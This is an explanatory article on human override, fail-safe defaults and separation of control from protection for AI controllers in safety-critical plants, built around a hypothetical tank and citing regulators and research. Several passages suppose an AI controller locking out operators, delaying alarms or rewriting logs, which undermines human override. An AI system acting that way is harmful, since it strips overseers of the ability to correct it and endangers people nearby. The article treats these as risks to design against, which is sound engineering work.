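# Human override and fail-safe design for AI controllers in safety-critical systems

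## How an AI controller fits into a safety-critical system

An AI controller uses a learned component, which is software trained on data, to choose control actions for physical equipment, such as how far to open a valve, how fast to run a pump or when to brake. An ordinary controller instead follows rules that an engineer wrote. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with chemical plants, power grids and cars. An AI controller in such a system will sometimes be wrong, and an intruder may take it over, so its designers have to decide in advance what can overrule it. They can provide human override, meaning a person's power to block, replace or stop the controller's action, or automatic protection that works outside the AI and needs no human attention. Many designs combine the two, and the dispute is over which should have final authority.

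Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology of an office. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how these parts usually fit together. An invented plant will serve as an example.

### Once round the control loop

The example plant is hypothetical, and its figures are illustrative. It is a single tank of liquid that would harm people nearby if it spilled. The tank overflows when the level reaches 10 m, and the level can rise by at most 2 cm a second. An AI controller sets the inflow and manages the plant's logins and network access.

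The loop starts at a sensor, which measures the level and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the target value for the level, say 6 m. It uses the difference to work out a command, which it sends to an actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Here the actuator is a motor that opens or closes the inlet valve. The valve changes the flow, which changes the level, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call the tank and its contents the process. This is closed-loop control because the result of each command feeds into the next one. In open-loop control, the settings stay the same regardless of the output, and in manual mode people do everything.

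An operator monitors all this on a display that shows the level, the valve position and their recent history, and can also use the display to change the set point. In a simple plant, the display takes its reading from the same sensor as the controller. If that sensor sticks at 5 m, the controller will keep the valve open to reach 6 m, and the operator will see a steady 5 m while the liquid rises.

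Hazardous plants therefore add a protection layer, which is equipment separate from normal control that acts only to prevent or limit an accident. On the tank, this could be a second level switch at 9 m, wired to its own shut-off valve. In chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, the protection layer is usually a safety instrumented system. It has dedicated sensors, logic, and valves or breakers, and it acts when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that these systems historically had no connection to the rest of the control system, while some modern ones exchange data or even share a device with it.

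The plant network connects the controller, the display, the engineers' workstations and often the company's office systems. Operational technology (OT) once ran on isolated, specialised hardware, but it has lost much of that isolation because it now uses standard computers and allows remote access. The network carries most of the control interface, which is any channel through which a controller receives measurements, instructions or updates, or sends commands. For the tank, these channels include the level signal, the set point that the operator types in, the route by which a supplier installs a new version of the model, and the line that carries commands to the valve. Since the AI controller also manages logins, it can change the accounts that give access to these channels.

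### Advice, targets and commands

The harm a wrong output can do depends heavily on where it enters the control loop. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, distinguishes an AI system's capability (how well it predicts or optimises) from its authority (what it can change in the plant). Koelemij's *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) places authority on a scale from recommendations to direct control. Three positions on that scale are enough for the tank.

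In an advice-only design, the AI system displays a recommendation, such as reducing the inflow by a third, and the operator decides whether to turn the valve down. A wrong recommendation moves no equipment unless the operator acts on it. This gives some protection, but less than it appears to, because advice also affects how operators read alarms and how close to the limits they think they are.

In the next position, the AI controller changes the set point while a conventional controller still moves the valve. NIST describes the general pattern as nested or cascading loops, in which one loop supplies the target for another. Engineers can program the inner, conventional controller to reject any target above 8 m, and that check works regardless of how the AI chose the target. But the inner controller doesn't check whether a permitted target is a good one. If nobody set a limit and the AI controller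 sets the target to 9.8 m, an inner controller that is working correctly will fill the tank to within 20 cm of the rim. At the maximum fill rate, the tank would then overflow in ten seconds.

With direct command, the AI controller itself sends the valve position. If it wrongly outputs "fully open", the valve opens as fast as the motor can turn, and only the protection layer can prevent a spill. The learned component may be no worse than when it only gave advice, but its output no longer passes through a person and a conventional controller, so the delay they added is gone. The AI controller can also issue several more commands before anyone has examined the first.

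The operator of an AI controller is commonly described as being in the loop or on the loop. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, so if the controller proposes opening a valve to 60%, the valve does not move until the operator agrees. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, so the valve moves at once and the operator may reverse it. The two arrangements differ most when the operator is busy or has left the room, because an unanswered action goes ahead only when the human is on the loop. Waiting for approval is then safe only if leaving things alone is safe. If a tank's inlet is already open and the controller proposes closing it, the tank overflows if nobody approves.

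NIST considers human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations, but it also notes that automatic controllers may be necessary because people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably.

### Safe states and the time available

A safe state is a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm. For the tank, this means the inlet is shut and the level is below the rim. Production stops, but the plant can stay in that state overnight. A fail-safe default is the action a system takes by itself when a part fails, chosen to lead to a safe state. If a spring closes the inlet valve whenever power or signal is lost, a cut cable stops the inflow. A valve that freezes in its last position has no fail-safe default, because it may have been open. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for planned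 NIST guidance, lists fail-safe operation among the stringent requirements that AI in critical infrastructure has to meet, along with deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output.

The spring acts only when power or signal is lost, which is an important limit for AI controllers. If a controller issues, with high confidence, a well-formed but wrong command to open the valve, power and signal are both intact and the spring does nothing. Catching that kind of error requires monitoring the level or checking the command itself.

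Security engineers use a fail-secure default, which locks access when something fails or looks suspicious, to protect data or control. This can conflict with fail-safe design. If the tank's AI controller detects a stolen password and locks every account, it may lock out both the thief and the operator who was about to close the inlet.

How much any of this matters depends on the process safety time, the time between a dangerous failure and the accident if nothing intervenes. At the tank's maximum rate of rise, a failure at level *h* metres leaves

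$$t = \frac{10 - h}{0.02}\ \text{seconds}$$

before the overflow. The sensor that stuck at 5 m gives 250 seconds, a little over four minutes. A wrong command at 8 m gives 100. The clock starts at the failure, whether or not anybody has noticed it, so an operator whose first warning is an alarm at 9 m has 50 seconds left however long the fault has existed. The protection layer has the same 50 seconds if its switch sits at 9 m, and its shut-off valve has to finish closing within them.

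### What AI controllers do today

AI already controls some equipment directly in heavy industry. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of plant control systems, announced in October 2025 that several AI agents were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This step removes corrosive and poisonous gases from raw natural gas with a solvent called amine, which is then cleaned with steam for reuse. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, assessed their reliability, and introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process "directly and autonomously". To limit the agents, Yokogawa connected them to the existing production control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply.

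The company reports 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions by operators. These are a supplier's early figures for its own product, and a detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement also does not list which valves or set points the agents may move. It is therefore unclear whether "direct" means valve positions or targets for conventional controllers underneath, which would be the most useful detail for judging safety.

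Learned control has a longer history in cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of roughly 9% and 13% in live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran in two commercial buildings with the building-management company Trane. The agent chose only the set points, and the buildings' existing controllers tracked them (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). When no available action was safe, the agent handed control back to the rule-based sequence that normally runs the chillers. This is a weaker safeguard than an outside monitor that can take control away, because it relies on the agent to give up control.

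The evidence from data centres is more recent than those field trials, and more mixed. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that operators of very large sites have used learned models to tune cooling set points, but notes that researchers rarely connect a model's predictive accuracy to energy actually saved. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a production data centre, using a controller trained on recorded data. Critics have faulted the most famous figure, a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy from 2016, for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The economics survey does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source shows that they used a learned controller and not just a predictive model.

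Driverless cars give the AI the most direct authority of these cases. The driving system steers, brakes and accelerates with nobody at the wheel, and the people involved are at the advisory end of the scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its remote staff answer specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. They do not watch the vehicles continuously, which would hardly be possible with about 70 staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or some 43 vehicles each. This arrangement fits neither of the two standard terms, because the person neither approves each action nor supervises, and the software determines when to ask for help. A small US-based team has more authority and was the only group that could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

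Driverless vehicles have two safeguards for when remote help is missing or wrong, but only the first is a fail-safe default. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on an inquiry into seven driverless-vehicle companies that began in February 2026, describes vehicles that go to a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they cannot reach remote staff in time. The second safeguard is the system's ability to ignore dangerous advice, which all seven companies claimed for their vehicles. However, the report cites a finding by US accident investigators that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One incident does not establish a failure rate, and outsiders cannot calculate one because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.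 The role of remote staff also varies between companies. Tesla told the inquiry that its remote staff can take over and drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour.

Outside road vehicles, AI still rarely has such authority. Koelemij writes that most current industrial AI acts as an advisor and leaves the final decision to an operator, engineer, planner or manager. Of the manufacturers in a Deloitte survey, 42% reported using machine learning and 40% generative or agentic AI, but only 18% reported "physical AI" or closed-loop systems. The share with AI in charge of a hazardous process is probably even lower, because the category includes physical AI of any kind. A May 2026 report by the market research firm IoT Analytics found that process manufacturers had most often deployed smart sensors, process automation and advanced process control, while AI optimisation was the technology they were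 most often still exploring. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with agencies from several countries, also gives mostly examples of prediction and support for operators.

None of these sources reports how many plants give their AI each level of authority. The closest evidence is about networks. The Finnish trade magazine ETN reports on a market survey by the IT company Advania, whose head of networks, Timo Lindfors, knows of no OT site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. This is one supplier's knowledge of one country, but the reasons he gives are general: a bad change can halt production or endanger people, and in many critical environments a second expert must check even a human expert's change before it is made.

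Lindfors expects the restrictions to loosen. He thinks operators will begin with tasks whose consequences they can contain and widen the limits as things go well, provided that the AI can present a plan for undoing each change before making it. This condition is sensible for a network setting, since operators can usually restore the old value. It is much weaker for the tank's inlet, because closing the valve again stops the inflow but does not recover the liquid that has already overflowed.

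## Whether one AI controller should run both the equipment and its network

The AI controller on the example tank sets the inflow and also manages logins and network access, two jobs that engineers have traditionally kept separate. Supporters of combining them argue that attacks and faults cross between the network and the equipment, so a controller confined to one side will react late or interfere with whatever controls the other. Opponents reply that keeping the jobs separate limits how far a single mistake can spread.

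### The case for combining them

Suppose the level in the tank is at 8 m and rising at the full 2 cm a second when an attacker launches a denial-of-service attack, flooding the plant network with junk traffic that delays or blocks legitimate messages. Suppose also that the inlet valve stays where it is when it loses its signal. With two separate controllers, the equipment controller sends a command to close the valve and receives no confirmation. It cannot tell a stuck valve from a blocked network, so it sends the command again. Meanwhile, the network controller detects the flood and cuts off the affected part of the network, which includes the valve. Each response is sensible on its own, but the inlet is still open and the tank will overflow in 100 seconds. A single controller could clear a path for the command, wait until the valve reports that it is shut, and only then isolate that part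 of the network.

This argument is particularly relevant to power engineers because they control distant equipment by remote command. Sahu, Venkatraman and Macwan (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Environment for Cyber-Resilient Power Distribution System*, point out that operating switches may not restore supply during an attack, since the attack can cut the connection that carries the commands. They want grid software to take in network and equipment data at the same time. Mao, Sahu and colleagues, in *Mitigating TCP Congestion* (2021), explain that when a command fails to arrive, the control centre typically retries a set number of times and then reports a failure, so the operator may not know whether the device is broken or the route to it is blocked. They largely blame the traditional view that information technology and operational technology are separate domains.

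Supporters also argue that when a system is failing, there may not be enough time to coordinate. According to Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, current methods are slow to identify the worst threats to a power system and to coordinate a response, and failures can cascade through the grid in the meantime.

The number of parties that have to coordinate is growing too. A virtual power plant is a large group of small generators, batteries and similar devices operated by one company. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, warn that a coordinated attack could disrupt the local distribution grid, the wider power system and the electricity market. That risk favours a defender with a wide view of the system, but they also explain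 that such a view is hard to get because most existing defences assume access to grid models that the operating company may not have.

### What the combined controllers achieved

Mao, Sahu and their colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated grids to study controllers that act on both the equipment and its network. The results support part of the case for using one controller for both, but less of it than a reader might conclude from the headline numbers.

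Mao and colleagues tested their controller on a standard grid with three substations, a control centre and nine buses, which are the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. The controller responds to congestion in the data network in two stages. It first adjusts the congestion window, which limits how much data a sender can put into the network. If that is not enough, it looks for another physical action that would solve the same grid problem using equipment outside the congested area, and suggests it to the operator. These actions include switching a breaker and changing a generator's reactive power, which affects voltage. The researchers generated 10,000 scenarios with different loads, generation and congestion, then trained the agent on 8,000 and tested it on the other 2,000. The agent needed 1.05 attempts on average to find an action that corrected the voltages and bypassed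 the congestion, compared with 2.89 for a similar agent that took no account of the network.

This large difference is mainly evidence for sharing information. The test covered the second stage, in which both agents chose among physical actions, so it did not evaluate the power to change the network. Mao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the data that the agent received and to the design of its reward, which it earned in full only for commands that avoided the congested area. An agent with no data on blocked routes will propose some commands that depend on them. The number of attempts also does not measure response time, and the researchers left the effect of processing delay on the grid for later work.

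The 2023 study by Sahu and colleagues comes closer to joint control. They simulated a distribution feeder, the part of a grid that delivers power to customers, with 123 buses in seven zones and a communications network of 18 routers. One kind of action changed where a router forwarded traffic, and the other opened or closed a switch to isolate a faulty section of line or restore supply. A run succeeded only when every critical load had power again and enough data had reached the grid operator. In the joint runs, the number of steps depended much more on the strength of the attack on the network than on the number of broken lines. Switching commands could get through once the network had a route that the attacker had not compromised, but the simulated switching did not complete the restoration without such a route.

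So problems in the equipment and the network are connected, as supporters of combining control claim. But the joint runs do not show that a single trained controller handles them better, because the software appears to have chosen actions on both sides at random. Sahu and colleagues report results only for agents trained on each side separately. Training cut the switching agent's steps by at least 40% in most scenarios, but a conventional method based on the feeder's branching layout did even better, taking about a third as many steps as random switching. The rerouting agent roughly matched a hand-written rule, and training made little difference on the largest network. The researchers suggest training each router separately there, which would mean more agents. They write that they built the learning environment anyway because the conventional switching method does not work once the network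 is part of the problem.

Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan (2025), in *ARM-IRL*, set up an agent that chooses both routes and switches on the 123-bus feeder. They use inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers the goal from an expert's demonstrations instead of receiving it as a formula. They describe the combined goal as harder to reach than either goal alone, because the grid and the network behave differently and affect each other only through the messages they exchange. The number of possible actions also grows quickly when one agent does both jobs. In one of their networks, the agent picks one of six routers and one of three onward routes, which gives 18 possible actions. If it also had to pick one of, say, ten switches, it would have 180.

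Adding the network reward to the grid reward could give an agent a high score when it had reached only one of the two goals, so the researchers changed the formula. Once an agent has reached one goal, it earns reward only for the other. A combined controller for the tank would raise the same difficulty in a more dangerous form. If it earned reward both for blocking intruders and for keeping the level steady, it might let the level become less steady in order to block more intruders. Someone would have to decide how much steadiness to trade for security, and that decision would be hard to see in the reward formula. With separate controllers, engineers can at least see where the two aims conflict.

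### One agent or several

Research on autonomous cyber defence, in which software responds to intrusions without waiting for a person, helps show whether good coordination needs a single controller. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024) describes two software agents that defend a simulated ship control system and learn to recover it from infection. Single agents rarely succeeded at this kind of task. The two agents also came to specialise, with one mostly containing the infection and the other mostly removing it.

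Each defender had its own policy, which selects actions, and needed a critic during training to estimate how good the current situation is. Training was stable whether the two agents had separate critics or shared one. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey, describes sharing a critic as a way to support cooperation during training while leaving each agent to act separately afterwards.

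The ship experiments are of limited relevance to the tank because both agents defended the same network and neither ran the engines. They compare one network defender with two, and don't test whether a defender should also control equipment. They are still evidence against the assumption that actions will be well coordinated only if one agent chooses all of them.

### How combining concentrates risk

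The main objection to having one AI controller run both the equipment and its network is that a single error or intruder could affect both. The objection would hold even if the controller were good at both jobs.

Suppose the tank's level sensor begins sending readings more often after maintenance, and the AI controller wrongly classifies them as forged. Because of this error, it blocks the sensor in its network role and ignores the readings in its equipment role, where it continues with its own estimate that the level is 5 m. The operator's display uses the same sensor, so it also stops updating. If the level was in fact 5 m when the sensor was blocked and the inlet is fully open, the tank overflows 250 seconds later unless the protection layer acts.

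With separate controllers, the network controller might still block the sensor by mistake, but the equipment controller would register the lost signal, and engineers can program it to close the valve when that happens. In the combined design, one wrong classification causes the fault and also disables the response to it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables two or more parts meant to back each other up. A faulty software update could do the same, since it would reach both functions at once.

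An intruder with stolen credentials can do more harm when one account holds every permission. The combined controller's credentials let the intruder open the inlet valve and lock out the operator who would have closed it. If the controllers are separate, the network controller's credentials let the intruder lock people out but not open the valve, while the equipment controller's credentials let the intruder open the valve but leave the operator able to log in and close it. Separate accounts give the intruder a second set of credentials to steal, but they are not a complete defence, because staff may store both passwords in the same place or the intruder may use one system to reach the other.

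The combined controller can also change the logs, alarms and displays that show operators a fault, and the accounts and network links they use to intervene. It can damage these even if there is no intruder and it has no hidden purpose. For example, it might give alarm messages a low priority to save capacity during an attack. If this delayed an alarm at 9 m by 30 seconds, the operator would have 20 seconds to act instead of 50. The controller might also lock out an operator whose attempt to override it looks like an intrusion. If it can also delete or rewrite logs, investigators may never find out why the override failed.

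Koelemij describes how a manipulated AI system could appear to run normally while it moves a plant towards danger in small steps. It might shift set points, change alarm priorities or delay maintenance, with each change looking reasonable by itself. If a separate system kept the logs and alarm settings, staff could check such changes against its records. A controller that also managed the logs and alarm settings could hide the pattern or fail to preserve it.

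### Why the optimiser should not be the protector

Process safety, the branch of engineering that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, already has a rule that the system running a process should not also be its last line of protection. Koelemij applies the rule to AI and writes that autonomous systems "should never become both optimizer and protector". The AI may advise, coordinate and optimise, but it must not change shutdown logic or the thresholds that trigger a shutdown, or suppress or bypass safety functions. The reasoning is that any operator, sensor or controller will eventually be wrong, so the process has to stay safe when that happens. This is one consultant's opinion and not a formal standard, but a short calculation shows how much the rule can help.

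The figures are illustrative. Suppose the tank's AI controller makes a dangerous error once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year, and that a separate protection layer fails once in every 100 occasions when the plant needs it. The expected accident rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001\ \text{accidents a year}$$

or one in 1,000 years. Now suppose the AI controller does both jobs, and whatever causes the dangerous error also stops it from protecting the tank. Every such error leads to an accident, so the rate becomes

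$$0.1 \times 1 = 0.1\ \text{accidents a year}$$

or one in 10 years, which is a hundred times higher.

The first result holds only if the protection layer is no more likely to fail during a control error than at any other time, and acts fast enough to prevent the overflow when it does work. Neither result accounts for intervention by an operator or another safeguard, or for accidents that start some other way. The 0.1 is an upper limit because some control errors would leave the protective function intact. Partly shared failures give a rate between the two.

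In the worst case, a combined controller would have to reduce its dangerous errors from one in 10 years to one in 1,000 years just to match the separate design. Supporters of combining could reply that a controller with better information will make fewer errors, which may be true, but no one can currently demonstrate a reduction that large. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

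This also means that nobody could properly establish the example's "once in 10 years" figure for a learned controller. The hundredfold ratio still holds, because it depends only on how often the protection layer fails, which engineers can estimate much more easily for a simple switch and valve than for a neural network.

The calculation is about combining control with protection, not equipment with its network. The tank's level switch at 9 m has its own wire to its own shut-off valve. As long as nobody can alter the switch over the network, it protects the tank equally well whoever manages the logins. But if technicians can change its threshold remotely, a controller that grants network access may be able to change it too, or give an intruder the access to do so. The controller would then have power over the switch, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. This is a realistic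 concern because, as NIST notes, some modern safety systems exchange data or share a device with ordinary control.

The quality of control still matters even when the protection layer is fully separate. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine might then shut down unnecessarily more often, which would shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its protection system. In the tank example, if a new AI controller doubled the dangerous errors to 0.2 a year, the accident rate would double to 0.002 a year, even with the protection layer as reliable as before.

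### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known example of a manufacturer giving up separate protection is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it aimed a far more intense electron beam at a metal target, so the target had to be in place before the beam came on. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, which are independent circuits and mechanical devices that prevent the beam from operating in an unsafe arrangement. AECL left some of these off the Therac-25 and relied more on the software that ran the treatment for safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients in the US and Canada received massive overdoses, and several of them died.

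*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs the accidents. In two of them, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator had quickly corrected the treatment settings on the screen. The software failed to register the change properly, and the machine delivered the beam in an unsafe configuration. A related fault was later found in the Therac-20's software, but there it blew fuses instead of overdosing patients, because that machine's hardware protection did not depend on the software. Such close comparisons of similar software errors with and without separate protection are rare.

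A good safety record can also mislead. The Therac-20's interlocks concealed the software fault by preventing its consequences, so years of safe operation were little evidence that the software was safe by itself. Similarly, when an AI controller has run for years behind a working protection layer, its record is evidence about the controller and the protection together, so it doesn't show that the controller would be safe if a manager removed the protection.

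The comparison has limits. The Therac-25 had no learned component and did not manage a network, and Leveson and Turner also blame the accidents on poor software engineering, overconfidence and an inadequate response to early reports. The accidents are strong evidence about merging control with protection, but only indirect evidence about merging equipment control with network control.

### What the nuclear regulators advise

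The three nuclear regulators extend the idea of separation to the AI itself, suggesting that nuclear applications may benefit from dividing an AI system into smaller, independent modules, each with a well-defined function. An error is then easier to confine to one module and trace to its cause, whereas the behaviour of a large, monolithic model can be difficult to interrogate, explain or diagnose. They also recommend clear system boundaries, with conventional systems limiting the AI's inputs and outputs. The plant depends less on the AI being right if those limits allow only safe outputs through.

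CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC are most cautious about AI whose failure could seriously affect safety and whose output people cannot check in a reasonable time. They write that such AI must either function properly or be backed by more robust systems that can mitigate its failure. They suggest that in many applications it may be effective to place the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, so that an unforeseen failure does not cause harm.

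The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and its discussion of modules does not cover a controller that also manages a network. Modular software would not by itself remove the dangers described for the tank. If the flow module and the login module run on one computer under one account, an intruder who steals that account still gains control of both. The permissions and equipment have to be divided as well as the code.

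### Shared information, separate permissions

Designers could resolve much of the disagreement by separating what a controller can read from what it can change. The supporters' best evidence is about letting one controller read data from both systems, while most of the risks described for the tank come from letting it change both. Both sides could therefore accept two controllers that share their data but cannot use each other's permissions.

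Sun, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space*, tested a controller of roughly this kind. It reads voltages, currents and the round-trip time of network messages. It acts only on electrical equipment (capacitors, batteries and transformer settings) and sends its recommended commands to an operator display. On a simulated 24-bus grid, adding the round-trip time to 86 electrical measurements helped distinguish stable from unstable conditions. During simulated denial-of-service attacks, the better of the two learning methods kept all voltages within 5% of their target. The researchers did not compare the controller with one that could also reconfigure the network, so the study shows that the restricted design can work but not whether the restriction reduces performance.

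For the tank, the division could look like this:

| Part of the plant | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment controller | Level, valve position, network delay, security alerts | Inflow, within fixed limits |
| Network controller | Network traffic, security alerts, level, valve position | Routes and ordinary logins |
| Protection layer | Its own level switch | Its own shut-off valve |
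| Operator | All of the above | Inflow and both controllers' settings, through a reserved account |

Neither AI controller can change the protection layer, the operator's reserved account, the alarm path or the stored logs. This restriction also deals with the conflict in the flooded-network example if engineers add two fixed rules. The network always reserves capacity for a command to close the inlet, and the network controller cannot isolate the valve until the valve has reported that it is shut. If that report never arrives, the protection layer can still reach the valve over its own wire.

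The remaining dispute is over how much performance is lost by separating control of the equipment from control of the network. If the equipment controller has to request a network change and waits two seconds for it, the tank rises by at most 4 cm, which is a small drawback of keeping the permissions separate. On a power grid, where a failure may spread before a request gets an answer, fixed rules might be too slow or too crude, and the argument for giving one controller both powers is stronger. Testing a combined controller against two separate controllers that share all their data would settle the dispute. The comparison by Mao and colleagues does not do this, because their baseline agent lacked both the network data and the power to change the network.

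## The case for giving a person the last word

Dividing permissions settles what each controller on the example tank can change, but not whose command takes effect when an operator and an AI controller give conflicting ones. If the AI controller is opening the inlet while the operator is trying to close it, the design has to give one of them priority. Supporters of human override would give it to the operator.

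The simplest reason to give a person the last word is accountability. After a tank overflows, investigators can ask an operator why the inlet stayed open, and a court can hold that person or the company responsible, whereas punishing a neural network would serve no useful purpose. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. An operator who has to answer for the tank should therefore have the authority to close its inlet, because without that authority the operator is only there to take the blame.

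People also know things that the sensors miss. The tank's controller reads the level, the valve position and some network data. The operator may know that a technician replaced the level sensor this morning and has not calibrated it, or that a contractor is working beside the tank. More training would not fix this, because the information never reaches the controller. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that even a machine that knew exactly what people wanted could choose a disastrous action if it lacked one key fact a person had.

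The remaining reason is that a person can use general knowledge to reason about situations nobody designed for. A learned component can give a confident wrong answer when conditions differ from its training data. A person has no experience of the new situation either, but an operator who sees a steady tank level while the inlet is open and the outlet is shut knows that something is wrong, because the incoming liquid should raise the level. Engineers could program that particular check, so the argument depends on the checks that nobody thought to program, which also makes it hard to test.

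Some supporters add that a plant that gives up human control may not be able to restore it. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in infrastructure, leaving fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want safeguards in place now, before changes become too costly. A company that removes the tank's manual controls would have to buy new ones and train people to use them before anyone could override the AI again.

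### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The fullest official statement of this view is the guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It advises owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but does not tell them to forbid it. One of the partners, the US intelligence agency NSA (2025), summarises the advice as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions, which leaves each plant to work out which decisions are critical.

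The agencies justify the limit on grounds of safety and the risk that an AI system will respond too slowly for the equipment. Human approval does not speed up the response and usually slows it further. The advice makes more sense for slow decisions, such as setting a new target level for the tank, while a conventional controller still makes the second-by-second adjustments to the valve.

CISA and its partners are firmer about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. One reason is that these models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, which is undesirable when deciding whether to shut down. This warning does not cover every learned controller. A small model trained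 only to regulate the tank's inflow has different weaknesses, and its designers can make it give the same output for the same input.

Their warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them applies to any AI that acts directly on equipment. Where AI is changing the control logic, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to bring a person into the decision. On the tank, the AI controller might operate without approval up to 7 m and then need the operator's agreement to go higher. Even at the maximum fill rate, that would leave 150 seconds before an overflow. Opponents of human override can cite the same warning, because operators can't respond to a problem until they notice it.

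The agencies also say that every process that uses AI should have a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the return when the AI performs badly. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The tank's owner would therefore have to pay to maintain a conventional level controller that may sit idle for years, and have operators practice running the valve by hand, since they can lose that skill.

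A weak point in the advice is that human approval adds little safety if the operator cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. The agencies recommend tools that explain a model's decisions, but consider it an open question whether these are adequate for OT. They also say that human involvement improves safety and reliability, but offer no measurements of either. The guidance is voluntary, so it is best read as nine agencies' shared judgement about sensible precautions.

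### European law and the American profile

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to trust automation too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

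Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires resilience to faults and to outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. Together, Articles 14 and 15 do not give a person the final say over every action. Article 14 lets the form of oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting, so a provider could comply with a human on the loop, backed by automatic protection.

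Whether the Act covers a controller depends on its use as well as its danger. The entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller on a water company's tank could be covered, while a similar one in a private chemical works might not be, unless the Act's separate rules for AI in regulated products applied to it.

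Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU postponed both through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The US has no equivalent duty, and its planned guidance, the critical-infrastructure profile that Sheh and Stanley outlined for NIST in April 2026, is still a concept note. The profile will build on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is also being revised. The note's examples leave open who should have the last word. They include compliance monitoring with a human in the loop and optimisation systems that alert human supervisors when conditions worsen, but also robots with automatic fail-safe controllers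 and agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously within tested limits.

### How to build an override

"Human override" can mean several different powers, and a designer has to choose which ones the operator gets. They differ most in what happens when nobody responds. For the tank, with an illustrative delay of 10 seconds for a veto, they might work like this:

| Power | What it does | If nobody responds |
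|---|---|---|
| Approve | The controller must get the operator's agreement before it acts | The valve stays where it is |
| Veto | The operator has 10 seconds to block a proposed change | The change goes ahead |
| Take over | The operator sets the valve and the AI's commands have no effect | The AI controller stays in charge |
| Stop | One button closes the inlet | The AI controller stays in charge |

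The tank's designers could require approval only for changes that raise the inflow, so that the AI controller could close the inlet at any time, even when nobody is there to approve it. A veto would suit small increases within a safe range. The level can rise by at most 20 cm during the 10 seconds allowed for a veto, so an operator who blocks the change in time loses little safety margin.

The override then needs its own path to the equipment, because a command from a stop button on the operator's screen travels over a network that the AI controller manages. Engineers can wire a physical button into the circuit that holds the inlet valve open, so that pressing it breaks the circuit and a spring closes the valve. The button should also trip the protection layer's separate shut-off valve in case the inlet valve sticks. To let the operator take over, a physical switch can connect the inlet valve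 to either the AI controller or a manual dial, so that the change doesn't depend on software.

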